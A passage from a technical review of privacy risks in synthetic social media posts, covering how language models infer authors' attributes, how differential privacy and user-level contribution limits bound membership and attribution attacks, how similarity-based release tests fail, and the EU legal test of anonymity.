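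As with direct access to the generator, people who end every post with the same slogan or row of hashtags would probably be most at risk. The repeated string appears hundreds of times in the training data, like a canary with hundreds of copies, and it follows ordinary text, which the generator is likely to produce.

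## Inferring personal attributes from synthetic posts

Attribute inference takes less effort than membership or user inference, because anyone can paste a synthetic post into a chatbot and ask where its author lives.

### Clues to age, place, job and health

Some posts state personal attributes outright. More often, a reader infers them by combining a detail in the post with general knowledge. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a commuter who complains about waiting at an intersection for a hook turn. GPT-4 inferred that the writer was in Melbourne, where hook turns are common. In an example from *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026), the writer mentions traffic near the Industrial Area, a district of Doha, and remembers coming home from school in 2010 to watch the Asian Games. Someone who was 12 to 17 in 2010 would be 28 to 33 in 2026.

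*GraphProfiler* (2026) tells a language model to estimate age from school and career timelines, children's ages and retirement, and to distinguish where someone grew up from where they live. Mentions of symptoms and medicines can reveal health conditions. For example, the invented post "week three on metformin and still queasy" suggests diabetes without naming it.

Such details are common on social media. Arefin and Hammad flagged details of personal life in 81.6% of their 250 Twitter histories and references to niche subjects in 66%, but age or other demographic identifiers in only 18.8%. A filter for stated ages would therefore miss most of the details a reader could use.

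Some attributes can be inferred only by combining several posts. *What Your Posts Reveal* (2026) introduces a test set of 50 invented users whose 500 posts contain planted clues. Of the exposed attributes, 8% are stated in a post, 29% can be deduced from hints, and 63% require clues from more than one post. These shares reflect the test's design, not how often real users reveal such information. Account labels matter here too, because an attacker without them can't tell which clues belong to the same user.

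### What models deduce from real accounts

Staab and colleagues collected 5,814 comments by 520 Reddit users from communities where people tend to reveal personal facts. The researchers read the profiles themselves and recorded what they could deduce about eight attributes. They then gave nine language models the comments, without the names of the communities, and asked for three guesses per attribute. GPT-4 did best. Its first guess matched the researchers' label 85.5% of the time, and at least one of its three guesses matched 95.2% of the time.

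| Attribute | GPT-4's first guess correct |
|---|---|
| Sex | 97.8% |
| Place of birth | 92.7% |
| Relationship status | 91.5% |
| Current location | 86.2% |
| Age | 78.3% |
| Occupation | 71.6% |
| Education | 67.8% |
| Income | 62.5% |

Random guessing would get sex right half the time but would almost never get location right, because the models had to name it without a list of options.

The 85% figure covers only the 1,066 labels about which the researchers were reasonably certain, so it doesn't mean that GPT-4 could profile 85% of Reddit users. The researchers deduced these labels themselves, and the users didn't confirm them. With 520 people and eight attributes, there were 4,160 possible labels, of which the researchers could fill in only about a quarter. GPT-4 matched most of the researchers' labels at about a hundredth of the cost.

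In a newer study of X users, Davoudi and colleagues gave models 50 real tweets by each of 383 verified users. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the right occupation 78% of the time from 18 groups and 62% of the time from 38, and it chose the right interest category 76% of the time. BART, a language model from 2019, reached 70% on the 18 occupation groups, so the task may have been fairly easy. Verified users with full profiles are often public figures who post about their work.

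Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2025), in *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 only an account's handle and let them look it up. They compared the models' guesses with what 1,384 users reported in a 2018 survey. Accuracy exceeded 50% for age, gender, social class and politics, except when o3 guessed politics. The researchers call this well above random chance, which is a weak baseline here. One of the four age groups runs from 25 to 64, and the median age in the survey was 33, so answering "25 to 64" every time would also be right for more than half the users. The middle categories for class and politics are similarly broad.

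All these models date from 2023 to 2025, and current ones can probably deduce more.

### Which clues survive rewriting

Removing names and places from a post leaves most of the clues. Staab and colleagues ran the Reddit comments through a commercial anonymiser from Microsoft, which replaced every location, date, age and organisation it recognised with asterisks. GPT-4 still identified the commenter's location about 55% of the time, down from 86%. Accuracy fell from 85% to 44% for attributes stated directly in the comments, but only from 78% to 64% for those that required reasoning. *Beyond PII* (2025) likewise reports that these tools do little against indirect clues such as landmarks.

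Language models can remove more of the clues to an author's attributes when asked to. *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) pairs two models. The first tries to infer the author's attributes and explains its reasoning, and the second rewrites the passages that revealed them. The first model then tries again on the new version. After three rounds, inference accuracy had fallen from 66.3% to 45.3%.

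People who rewrite real posts to make synthetic ones usually want to keep the meaning. A mention of a hook turn, which suggests that the writer lives in Melbourne, or of metformin, which suggests diabetes, would therefore survive even a rewrite in the style of Virginia Woolf. Regional spelling and slang, which also help a model guess where someone lives, would probably disappear.

Other ways of generating posts preserve clues less reliably. A model that writes new posts from examples may invent a detail or move a real one into a different story, and a fine-tuned model blends many people's details unless it has memorised a specific one. An attacker may therefore infer a home town for a fictional person.

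Few studies have measured attribute inference on rewritten text. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers to predict personal traits from people's writing. They then had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini polish the texts, and applied the same classifiers to the polished versions. The table gives F1 scores. The last column, calculated from the others, is the share of the classifier's advantage over guessing that remained after rewriting.

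| Trait | Original text | Rewritten text | Guessing | Advantage left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.694 | 0.623 | 0.495 | 64% |
| Political party | 0.664 | 0.591 | 0.490 | 58% |
| Age group | 0.351 | 0.260 | 0.244 | 15% |

Rewriting removed most of the evidence of age but less than half of the evidence of gender and party. An attacker who trained on rewritten text would probably do better, as in authorship attribution. After rewriting, the classifiers more often labelled authors as older, male or Democrats, so an attacker could misjudge many people in the same way. The gender and party labels appear to come from a set of 710 texts connected with the US Congress, so the results may not carry over to tweets.

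*RL-Finetuned LLMs for Privacy-Preserving Synthetic Rewriting* reports an experiment in which four systems rewrote tweets averaging 24 tokens and a classifier predicted each author's gender. The F1 scores were 0.50, 0.53, 0.60 and 0.36, where guessing gives about 0.5 if the classes are balanced. The first system kept 82% of the names, places and similar details and the third kept only 17%, yet the classifier did better on the third, so deleting such details doesn't necessarily hide gender. The paper gives no score for the original tweets, so it is unclear how much protection any of the systems added. It also describes the test inconsistently, in one place as training on the rewritten tweets and testing on the originals, and in another as testing on the rewritten tweets.

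Alizadeh's team had GPT-4o write 30 tweets for each of 48 invented people, posted them on X and asked web-browsing models to infer each person's traits. X suspended 21 of the accounts, and accuracy on the remaining 27 was lower than for the surveyed users. The models seem to have relied little on the tweets, since they guessed gender and politics about as well for the suspended accounts, where they could see only a name and a picture. Because the people were invented, the experiment can't show whether synthetic posts expose a real source user.

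There is even less evidence about health, because none of these studies tested whether a model can infer an illness from a synthetic post. *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026) found a related leak in machine-written summaries of patients' records. A simple classifier based on word counts predicted patients' race better than chance, although the summaries rarely mentioned race. The researchers suspect that illnesses, medicines and social circumstances revealed it.

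No published study appears to have run attribute inference on synthetic social media posts and checked the guesses against the source users' real attributes. Davoudi and colleagues labelled the occupations and interests of 383 people and had language models write new tweets in each person's style, but they ran attribute inference only on the real tweets.

### A pattern or a person

An attacker can learn something true about a person from a synthetic corpus even if that person contributed nothing to it. Suppose one about medicines shows that people who complain about a certain tablet usually have epilepsy. Anna mentions the tablet on another site, and the attacker concludes that she has epilepsy. The attacker would have reached the same conclusion if Anna had never contributed to the corpus, because the pattern holds for the tablet's users in general.

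Now suppose the corpus contains a post by a lighthouse keeper who has twin daughters and has just had a seizure. Anna fits that description, and the post exists only because the maker used one of hers, so leaving her out would have protected her. *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) likewise counts it as a privacy violation if synthetic data reveals significantly more about someone because the maker included their record.

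The first case can still harm Anna, because an insurer doesn't care whether it learned about her epilepsy from a general pattern or from her own post. But a publisher can't prevent this harm by protecting her posts, and discovering such patterns is often the reason for releasing the corpus.

A language model's general knowledge complicates the distinction. GPT-4 had already learned to associate hook turns with Melbourne, so the corpus reveals only that a particular account complained about one. If the release keeps account labels and rewrites each post, every synthetic account depends entirely on one person's posts, so almost anything specific that an attacker deduces from it is an individual leak. Even if the attacker doesn't yet know whose account it is, the deduced attributes help identify the person. Location, gender and date of birth together uniquely identify about half of the US population.

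### Subtracting what the attacker would have known anyway

If an attack guesses people's home towns correctly 70% of the time, that figure doesn't separate guesses based on general patterns from guesses that depend on a person's own posts having been used to make the synthetic text. *Neighborhood Watch* (2026) warns that without a comparison dataset, a test may only measure how well the attacker can fill in a missing value from general patterns. Giomi, Wehmeyer and colleagues (2022) built such a comparison into Anonymeter, a free tool for synthetic tables, which they describe in *A Unified Framework for Quantifying Privacy Risk in Synthetic Data*. Anonymeter measures three risks named in European data protection guidance, including inference.

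Anonymeter needs two groups of real people, a training group whose records were used to train the generator and a control group whose records were not. The attacker knows some facts about each target, such as age and postcode, finds the synthetic record that best matches those facts, and uses its value for the unknown attribute as the guess. The tool counts correct guesses in both groups. It also makes random guesses, and if the attack does no better than these, it marks the test as invalid instead of reporting no risk.

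The control-adjusted risk is

$$R=\frac{r_{\text{train}}-r_{\text{control}}}{1-r_{\text{control}}},$$

where each $r$ is the share of correct guesses in that group. Suppose the attacker guesses the home towns of 70% of the source users and 62% of the control group. Then

$$R=\frac{0.70-0.62}{1-0.62}=\frac{0.08}{0.38}\approx 21\%.$$

Of every 100 source users, the attacker would have got about 62 right from general patterns. Of the other 38, the attack got eight right because the generator had used their records.

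Because the gap is divided by 38%, the risk depends on the control rate as well as the gap. If the attack had been right for 18% of source users and 10% of the control group, the gap would still be eight percentage points, but the risk would be only 9%. A publisher should therefore report both success rates with the adjusted figure.

A precise estimate also requires many people. With 100 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval around the 21% runs from below zero to almost 50%. With 2,000, the number of guesses Giomi's team used per attack, it runs from about 14% to 28%.

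To check the measure, Giomi and colleagues mixed real training records into a set of unrelated ones. The reported risk rose in proportion to the share of training records and was about zero when there were none. On synthetic tables, the adjusted risk is often small. In *Generating High-quality Privacy-preserving Synthetic Data* (2026), the average ranged from about 4% on one table to 12% on another. On the first table, an attack that predicted income did about equally well whether it learned from real or synthetic records, as one would expect if it relied mostly on general patterns.

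The 21% average could come from a slightly better guess about everyone or from the complete exposure of eight people in a hundred. *Position* (2026) cites studies of health records and other tabular data in which the averages looked harmless but the risk was concentrated on rare or unusual records.

No published study appears to have applied this comparison to synthetic posts. A publisher could do so by tossing a coin for each user and generating the corpus only from the posts of users whose coin lands heads. The attacker would get a few other posts by every user, search the corpus for the most similar synthetic posts, and have a language model guess where the user lives. The model's accuracy on the excluded users would show how much it can infer without their posts in the corpus. The difference in accuracy between the two groups would be a lower limit on the risk, since a better attack might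 find more.

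## Differential privacy and limits on each user's contribution

An attack can only show that a release leaks at least a certain amount. Differential privacy sets an upper limit that holds for every attack, including ones not yet invented. The publisher enforces this limit by adding a calibrated amount of noise while making the corpus. Raising a generator's temperature also adds randomness but sets no such limit.

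### The limit on any attacker

Let $\mathcal M$ be the process that turns real posts into a release. It must involve chance, so the same posts can lead to different releases. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two collections that are identical except that one contains a record the other lacks. The process is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible releases,

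$$\Pr[\mathcal M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\mathcal M(D')\in S]+\delta.$$

Suppose $D$ contains Anna's post and $D'$ does not. An attacker reads the release and either accuses Anna of being in the data or doesn't. Let $S$ be all the releases that would lead to an accusation. The probability on the left is then the attack's true positive rate, and the one on the right is its false positive rate, so

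$$\text{TPR}\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\text{FPR}+\delta.$$

With $\varepsilon=2$, an attacker with a 1% false positive rate can identify at most 7.4% of members, plus $\delta$. The best attack on the social media posts about medicines identified 46% of members at a 5% false positive rate. At that rate, $\varepsilon=2$ would have capped the share at 37%, and $\varepsilon=1$ at 14%.

The definition also holds with $D$ and $D'$ swapped, which gives a second limit, $\text{TPR}\le 1-e^{-\varepsilon}(1-\text{FPR}-\delta)$. The table shows the stricter of the two, ignoring $\delta$.

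| $\varepsilon$ | Most members an attacker can catch at 1% false positives |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6% |
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4% |
| 4 | 54.6% |
| 5 | 99.3% |
| 8 | 99.97% |

Ponomareva and colleagues call the privacy guarantee strong for values up to 1 and reasonable for values up to 10. According to the table, the upper half of the reasonable range guarantees almost no privacy. They defend the range on the grounds that the limit assumes an attacker who knows every other record and has unlimited computing power, while real attackers have far less knowledge and computing power. They therefore want publishers who use such values to also test their own systems by attacking them.

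The other parameter, $\delta$, allows for rare failures. A process that published one post in 10,000 at random, word for word, would satisfy the definition with $\varepsilon=0$ and $\delta=1/10{,}000$. Publishers therefore need a $\delta$ smaller than one divided by the number of records.

Differential privacy limits attribution in the same way. If the guarantee covers all of Anna's posts, the probability that an attacker names her is at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times what it would be if she had contributed nothing, plus $\delta$. An attacker who would otherwise pick her from 250 candidates 0.4% of the time could pick her at most 3% of the time at $\varepsilon=2$. Pooling her synthetic posts doesn't raise this limit, because the guarantee covers the whole release.

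The differential privacy guarantee holds for anything later computed from the output, provided the computation doesn't use the real posts again. A publisher who trains a generator with differential privacy can therefore sample any number of posts from it without weakening the guarantee. The word-pair attack by Meeus and colleagues worked better on larger corpora, but the same privacy limit applies here to a corpus of any size.

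### Adding noise during training

Most publishers who want this guarantee for text would use DP-SGD, a modified form of the standard training method. At each step, ordinary training takes a batch of $B$ posts and computes a gradient $g_i$ for each, which is a list of the changes to the weights that would make that post more probable. It then averages the gradients and updates the model. DP-SGD changes the average to

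$$\tilde g=\frac1B\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B}\frac{g_i}{\max(1,\lVert g_i\rVert/C)}+\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2C^2\mathbf I)\right).$$

The fraction clips each gradient to a maximum length $C$. If $C$ is 1, a gradient of length 4 shrinks to a quarter of its size, and one of length 0.5 stays as it is. Clipping prevents any one post from changing the sum by more than $C$. The second term adds random noise proportional to $C$ to every number in the sum, which hides a change of that size.

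When many posts push the model in the same direction, their gradients add up while the noise stays the same. The model therefore learns what the posts have in common and mostly misses what only one of them contains. DP-SGD needs large batches for the same reason. Every step uses up some privacy, and accounting software computes the final $\varepsilon$ from the noise level, batch size and number of steps.

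Ullah, Aketi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Efficient DP-SGD for LLMs with Randomized Clipping* that the fast methods for clipping each text's gradient separately need extra memory for every text in the batch. This memory is proportional to the square of the text's length or of the model's width, whichever is smaller. They reduce it by estimating the norm of each gradient instead of computing it exactly. Short posts need less extra memory, since the square of the length is 3,600 for a text of 60 tokens and over a million for one of 1,024 tokens.

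To save computation, training software often packs several short posts into one sequence, and some packing tools split a post across two sequences. The guarantee then covers something other than a post unless the publisher adjusts the accounting. Ponomareva and colleagues recommend turning packing off. They also warn that the accounting usually assumes a separate random draw for each record in each batch, whereas most software shuffles the data and works through it in order. The true $\varepsilon$ can then be up to four times the reported one.

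### Leaving the model untrained

Some methods need only the ability to prompt someone else's model. Private evolution starts with synthetic posts that the model writes without seeing any real ones. Each real post then counts as a vote for the synthetic post closest to it in meaning. The publisher adds noise to the vote counts, keeps the most popular synthetic posts, asks the model for variations on them, and repeats the vote. Aug-PE, which left little measurable trace of the medicine posts in the tests by Sun and colleagues, is a version of private evolution for text.

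The real posts never enter a prompt, and each can change the count by only one vote. But the publisher must describe the data to the model without quoting it, and the model must already be able to write that kind of text, so the method may work for restaurant reviews but fail for posts in the slang of a small forum. Ponomareva and colleagues prefer this method when the private collection is small or $\varepsilon$ must be very low, and otherwise expect DP-SGD to produce better text.

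A second group of methods puts real posts into prompts. The publisher splits the posts among many parallel prompts, each asking for a similar post, then combines their predictions for the next word and adds noise. The publisher adds the chosen word to every prompt and repeats the process. *Evaluating Differentially Private Generation of Domain-Specific Text* (2025) points out that the privacy loss can grow with every token, which limits the size of the corpus. For the same total privacy loss, a publisher should therefore be able to generate more captions than essays.

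### One post or one person

All these guarantees depend on what counts as one record. If it is a post, the definition compares collections that differ by one post, and a person with $k$ posts gets only

$$\left(k\varepsilon,\ \delta\,\frac{e^{k\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}\right).$$

With $\varepsilon=2$ per post, someone with two posts has an effective $\varepsilon$ of 4, and an attacker could detect up to 54.6% of such people at a 1% false positive rate. With three posts, the limit is 99.8%. With 100 posts, the effective $\varepsilon$ is 200, so the guarantee puts practically no limit on the attacker. To give that person an overall $\varepsilon$ of 2 with a per-post guarantee, the publisher would need $\varepsilon=0.02$ per post.

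The formula gives a worst-case bound for any method. Exact calculations for DP-SGD give tighter bounds, but the users who post the most always get the least protection. A single published $\varepsilon$ would therefore represent very different levels of protection for the most and least prolific of the 132 influencers.

Ponomareva and colleagues observe that most papers on private synthetic text don't discuss the protected unit, which suggests that they protect single texts. Even then, the protection depends on the text's length. According to *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), the same $\varepsilon$ protects sequences of 32 tokens and of 128 tokens to substantially different degrees. A claim that a corpus of tweets has $\varepsilon=2$ is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows whether the protected unit is a fragment, a tweet or an account.

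### Protecting everything a user wrote

User-level differential privacy compares collections that differ by all of one person's posts. The simpler of two ways to achieve it is to cap the number of posts per user, train with ordinary DP-SGD, and adjust the privacy accounting for the cap. A publisher can also sample users instead of posts, average the gradients of each sampled user's posts, clip that average, and add noise.

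*Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Chua, Huang and colleagues, 2024) measured how much this protection reduces model quality by fine-tuning GPT-2 small, a 2019 model, on 240,000 Enron emails. The median sender had two emails and the most prolific had 5,049. The table gives the model's perplexity on unseen emails under the capping method; lower is better.

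| Emails kept per sender | $\varepsilon=1$ | $\varepsilon=3$ | $\varepsilon=8$ | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35.7 | 32.0 | 30.1 | 23.0 |
| 5 | 34.3 | 30.9 | 28.7 | 19.9 |
| 10 | 35.2 | 31.5 | 28.5 | 19.5 |

Even at $\varepsilon=8$, the private model had a perplexity of about 29, equivalent to choosing among 29 equally likely options per token, compared with 20 for the ordinary model. The cap itself raised perplexity only slightly unless it was very low. Averaging gradients by sender instead of capping gave slightly lower perplexity at $\varepsilon=1$ (34.0) and slightly higher perplexity at $\varepsilon=8$ (29.9). The effect of privacy on perplexity also depends on the text. On summaries of books, with each book as the protected unit, $\varepsilon=1$ raised perplexity only from 25.6 to 27.3.

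Charles, Ganesh and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy*, also found that the second method performed better when users' texts were diverse or the privacy requirement was strict. Their experiments used models with up to hundreds of millions of parameters and data from up to hundreds of thousands of users. Newer work has used models of similar size. *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (2026) uses GPT-2 Medium for its user-level experiments on the Enron emails. The standard software libraries still protect only single texts, so a publisher who wants to sample by user must modify the training code.

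The small number of people is a harder obstacle than the software. Ponomareva and colleagues say that fine-tuning a large language model with differential privacy typically takes at least tens of thousands of protected units. If the unit is a person, the 132 influencers and the 627 Twitter users both fall far short of that number.

User-level privacy also rules out releasing synthetic accounts that each imitate one source user, as in the 2016 Twitter experiment, because removing a user would visibly change or delete an account. Under a strong user-level guarantee, the account made from Anna's posts must look much like one made from anybody else's. Ponomareva and colleagues, who make this point about synthetic data for individual devices, suggest first generating invented user profiles under differential privacy and then writing an account for each profile. Researchers would get realistic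 differences between accounts, but no account would correspond to a real person.

Accounts also don't correspond exactly to people. If a corpus protects each account at $\varepsilon=1$, someone with two accounts has an effective $\varepsilon$ of 2, and the publisher usually won't know it.

A reply or quoted post can belong to several people, which complicates limits on each person's contribution. *It's My Data Too* (2025) shows that keeping as many texts as possible while capping everyone's share is easy if each text has one owner, but computationally intractable in general if texts have several. Its practical method picks texts one at a time and favours those with fewer owners. *Scalable contribution bounding to achieve privacy* (2025) describes a version for very large collections. In a social media corpus, favouring texts with fewer owners would probably remove long conversations first.

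### Caps, duplicates and cheaper measures

Kandpal and colleagues tested whether simpler measures would stop user inference. Gradient clipping without noise did nothing on the news data, because the gradients of the planted users, who repeated a phrase in every text, were no larger than other users'. Early stopping helped little, because the attack had reached 95% of its final AUC after 5% of the training on news and 18% on Reddit, when further training would still have improved the model considerably.

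Capping each user's texts worked better. On news, the AUC for planted users fell from 77% with 100 documents each to almost chance with five, and Reddit showed a similar trend. A cap should therefore help protect people who end every post with the same slogan. However, the dataset needs enough users that sufficient text remains after the publisher discards most of what the prolific ones wrote. With the 132 influencers, a cap of five posts each would leave 660 posts.

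Removing duplicates is even easier. About 11% of the news articles were exact copies of another article on the same site, and deleting them lowered the attack's AUC from 65.7% to 59.1%. The Reddit comments and emails had no duplicates, and the attack still worked on them. Deduplication also misses a phone number or handle that appears in fifty differently worded posts.

The team then applied DP-SGD to the Enron emails, protecting each email and not each sender.

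| | $\varepsilon=2$ | $\varepsilon=8$ | $\varepsilon=32$ | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation loss | 2.77 | 2.71 | 2.67 | 2.43 |
| AUC | 64.7% | 66.7% | 67.9% | 88.1% |
| Caught at 1% false positives | 8.8% | 8.8% | 10.3% | 4.4% |
| Caught at 5% false positives | 11.8% | 10.3% | 10.3% | 27.9% |

The attack became much weaker overall, but at the strictest threshold it caught six people (8.8%) instead of three (4.4%). That rise is probably noise, because only 68 of the 136 employees were in the training data. Even so, the result is not evidence that protecting single emails helps the most exposed senders.

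Private training took 24 hours instead of an hour and a half, and a third of the way through its first pass over the data, the ordinary model had already reached a lower loss than the private models ever did. Some of the drop in AUC may have come simply from the private models learning less about everyone. The AUC also barely changed between $\varepsilon=2$ and $\varepsilon=32$, although $\varepsilon=32$ gives no meaningful guarantee even for a single email.

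### Protection beyond the formal limit

Noise often protects people better in practice than the guarantee implies. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers in the training data of four small models, each between one and 50 times. They gave each model the text that came before an address or number and checked whether the model produced the address or number itself. Without protection, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B produced at least half of those that occurred ten times, and Gemma 3 1B at least half of those that occurred 50 times. Clipping alone raised the number of repetitions needed to reach that rate for the first two models but not for the third.

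Attacks recovered nothing from any model trained with DP-SGD at $\varepsilon=5$, even when a detail was repeated 50 times in the training data. The formal guarantee for a detail that occurs 50 times is $\varepsilon=250$, which is too weak to be meaningful. But reproducing a whole phone number is much harder than detecting that someone's posts were in the data, so the result doesn't show that membership or user inference would also fail.

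Mitchell and colleagues used far less noise, about 0.4% of the clipping length, when they fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on the Enron emails with each canary included once. The formal limit on $\mu$, their measure of how far apart seen and unseen texts score, was about 570 even under favourable assumptions. Yet the attack's actual $\mu$ stayed below 1.35 for every kind of canary except those that Gemma itself had written. The model needed 2,700 steps to match the loss of ordinary fine-tuning, compared with about 1,200 with clipping but no noise.

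A publisher who had tested that model with genuine emails or random strings could have judged it safe, even though the Gemma-written canaries showed a worrying leak. These tests attacked the model itself, so they don't show how much a corpus sampled from it would reveal.

### How useful private text is

Recent results for private synthetic text are mixed. *Guided Diffusion for Trustworthy Synthetic Text Generation* (2026) reports a downstream task score that approaches the 34.60% from fine-tuning on the real private texts. Sun and colleagues compared methods on nine datasets in *SynBench* and call the problem unsolved. Quality fell further on datasets that differed more from the generator's original training text, and they could still measure membership signals under strict privacy budgets.

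They also suspect that some published results look too good because the generator had already seen part of the "private" data. For the same reason, good results on reviews or news may not carry over to new slang, minority languages or the vocabulary of a small community. There is little evidence on short posts, and low perplexity on emails is a poor guide to whether a private corpus of tweets would keep the hashtags and abbreviations researchers want to study.

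### What the guarantee leaves open

Differential privacy limits what a release reveals because a person contributed, but it doesn't protect someone whom other people write about. Suppose fifty neighbours each post about the arrest of a man who may never have posted himself. If the corpus protects each user at $\varepsilon=1$, the guarantee covering the arrest weakens to $\varepsilon=50$. Ponomareva and colleagues give the example of a family whose members each discuss one relative's illness. They advise publishers to replace names, addresses and similar details with realistic invented ones before training, as an extra precaution.

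The guarantee also covers only the data used in private training. If the base model trained on someone's public posts before the publisher fine-tuned it privately, the published $\varepsilon$ does not account for that earlier exposure. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes Google's attempt to close this gap by training a one-billion-parameter model with differential privacy from the start. The model still performs worse than models trained without differential privacy, and its guarantee applies to each sequence of text rather than to each person.

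Prompts can bypass the protection too. Suppose a publisher trains a generator with a strong user-level guarantee, then pastes three of Anna's posts into the prompt to make the output livelier. The guarantee covers only the training, not what the model copies from the prompt, so the output is as open to attribution as any other prompted imitation. Asking for the voice of a famous novelist doesn't reduce the source users' privacy, since that style doesn't come from them. A prompt that the publisher wrote after reading the private posts carries information from them, even if it quotes none. So does a list of account names or rare topics used to steer the generator, unless the list is already public or the publisher also added noise when compiling it.

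## Release tests and the legal meaning of anonymous

A publisher without a differential privacy guarantee has to test the finished corpus. The usual tests check for copied passages, measure how close the synthetic posts are to real ones, or simulate an attack.

### Copies and near-copies

The publisher can search for copies by deleting any synthetic post that shares a sequence of, say, eight words with a source post. This would catch most of the sentences that Gemini copied from its examples. It would miss paraphrases and copied posts shorter than eight words, and it would leave the word pairs that reveal training posts even when the generator copied nothing longer.

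The search also flags harmless posts. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) points out that copying a real record need not disclose anyone's identity, for example if 250 people in the population share that record. Many people have written "happy birthday, have a great day", so a synthetic copy identifies nobody.

A distance test instead measures closeness, for example between embeddings. Synthetic posts about trains resemble real posts about trains, so the publisher needs a benchmark, usually a set of real posts that the generator never saw. The corpus passes if its closest 5% of posts are no closer to the source posts than the closest 5% of the held-back posts.

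Companies sell this kind of test for tables of personal data. Ganev and De Cristofaro (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Similarity-based Privacy Metrics*, examined twelve such companies. Almost all claimed to comply with privacy laws, and five relied on similarity tests without offering differential privacy. The researchers then constructed synthetic tables that pass every test but still leak private data. One was an exact copy of the held-back records, which passes because its distances match the benchmark perfectly, even though it publishes half of the private data. Another contained every unusual training record, slightly altered, along with a huge number of copies of one harmless record.

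The second failure could easily happen by accident with posts. Suppose 100 of 10,000 synthetic posts are near-copies of real ones. The test compares the distance of roughly the 500th closest post with the benchmark, and 100 near-copies barely change that distance. Reading the closest few hundred posts would reveal the copies.

Test scores can also reveal training data. Some companies let customers generate new data, add records to it and run the tests again. An attacker can add one record and see whether the share of exact matches changes. If it does, that record was in the training data. This took two requests and worked perfectly against all five generators that Ganev and De Cristofaro tried. By repeatedly adjusting records and watching the scores, they also reconstructed 78% to 100% of the most unusual training records. Training the generator with differential privacy doesn't stop this,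 because the scores are calculated from the real data without added noise.

Publishers can avoid these attacks by releasing one fixed corpus and keeping the scores private, but they remain exposed if they put a generator online with a "similarity to source" score next to each output.

### Simulated attacks

Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso (2020), in *Synthetic Data*, tested releases by attacking them. They picked a real record, trained generators on samples with and without it, and trained a classifier to tell the resulting synthetic tables apart. The classifier then had to decide whether a new synthetic table came from data that included the record. They defined the privacy gain as

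$$\text{gain}=1-(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}).$$

If the classifier gives a positive result for 60% of the tables made with the record and 40% of those made without it, the gain is 0.8. Publishing the real table gives a gain of 0, because anyone can look the record up.

Records chosen at random had a gain close to 1. But in a table of Texas hospital data, four of the five unusual records the researchers selected had an average gain below 0.8 under their simplest attack, and one had a gain below 0.005 with one generator. Which record was most exposed depended on the generator and the features the attacker used, so a publisher can't predict the risk from someone else's test. Stadler and her co-authors conclude that studies based on similarity severely underestimate the danger.

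The researchers also attacked two generators with differential privacy at $\varepsilon=0.1$, which should have guaranteed a gain of at least 0.89. Two of the five unusual records had a gain below 0.1. The software had read each column's range and possible values from the private data, a step the guarantee did not cover. After they fixed this, most of the gains rose above 0.89.

These results come from tabular data, and the pattern may differ for posts. Sun and colleagues found that unusual posts were no more exposed than ordinary ones, so a publisher of posts should test attacks on a random sample as well as on the most unusual posts. Classifiers gave very uneven results on imitated blog posts, so the failure of one attack is little evidence that others would fail.

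### Divergence as a stand-in for privacy

For text, some researchers use the difference in wording between a synthetic post and its source as a proxy for privacy. In *Evaluating Synthetic Data Generation from User Generated Text*, Chim, Ive and Liakata define divergence as one minus the BLEU score, so 0 means a copy and 1 means no shared wording. They rewrote about 17,800 posts from 500 timelines on TalkLife, a peer-support platform for mental health. Their attacker searched the full posting histories of 37,900 users for near-duplicates of each synthetic post and named the user with the most matches. The table gives the share of timelines that the attack linked to the right user. Random guessing would succeed 0.003% of the time.

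| Rewriting method | Divergence | Timelines re-identified |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based edits | 0.22 | 99% |
| Translation into German and back | 0.51 | 97% |
| Translation into Chinese and back | 0.75 | 73% |
| Paraphrasing model (STRAP) | 0.84 | 45% |
| Paraphrase by Llama 2 | 0.96 | 5% |
| Rewriting with noise (DP-BART) | 0.98 | 0% |

Divergence predicts the attack's results well, but this is almost inevitable because both depend on surface overlap. The attack relies on shared three-character sequences, and divergence measures shared word sequences. An attacker who collects facts about the writer, as Lermen's team did, could still succeed against a paraphrase with a divergence of 0.96. However, the attacker in this study had the source posts, which many attackers would not.

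Divergence is a worse proxy for attribute inference. On a set of tweets whose makers had estimated each author's race from dialect, a classifier predicted that estimate with 88% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. The rule-based edits, with a divergence of only 0.18, lowered accuracy to 66%, and a paraphrasing method with a divergence of 0.91 lowered it to 65%. German back-translation changed the wording far more than the edits did, yet left accuracy at 80%.

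The 0% in the last row is also little evidence of protection from the formal guarantee, since $\varepsilon=50$ for each post barely limits an attacker. The rate was 0% because the noise had destroyed the text. One tweet about people being "drawn" became "This article is over 2 years old". A model trained on the noisy TalkLife posts captured only 4% of the stretches in which a user's mood was gradually changing, compared with 34% for a model trained on the real posts. Chim and colleagues state that their measurements are not a formal privacy guarantee.

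### The European test of anonymity

European Union data protection law covers any information about an identified or identifiable person but not anonymous information. An online identifier such as a handle can identify someone even without a name. Whether a person is identifiable depends on "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the publisher or anyone else, taking into account their cost, the time they take and the technology available. The Court of Justice of the EU quotes this test in *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025). The test comes from the regulation that binds EU institutions, which courts interpret in line with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the law for everyone else.

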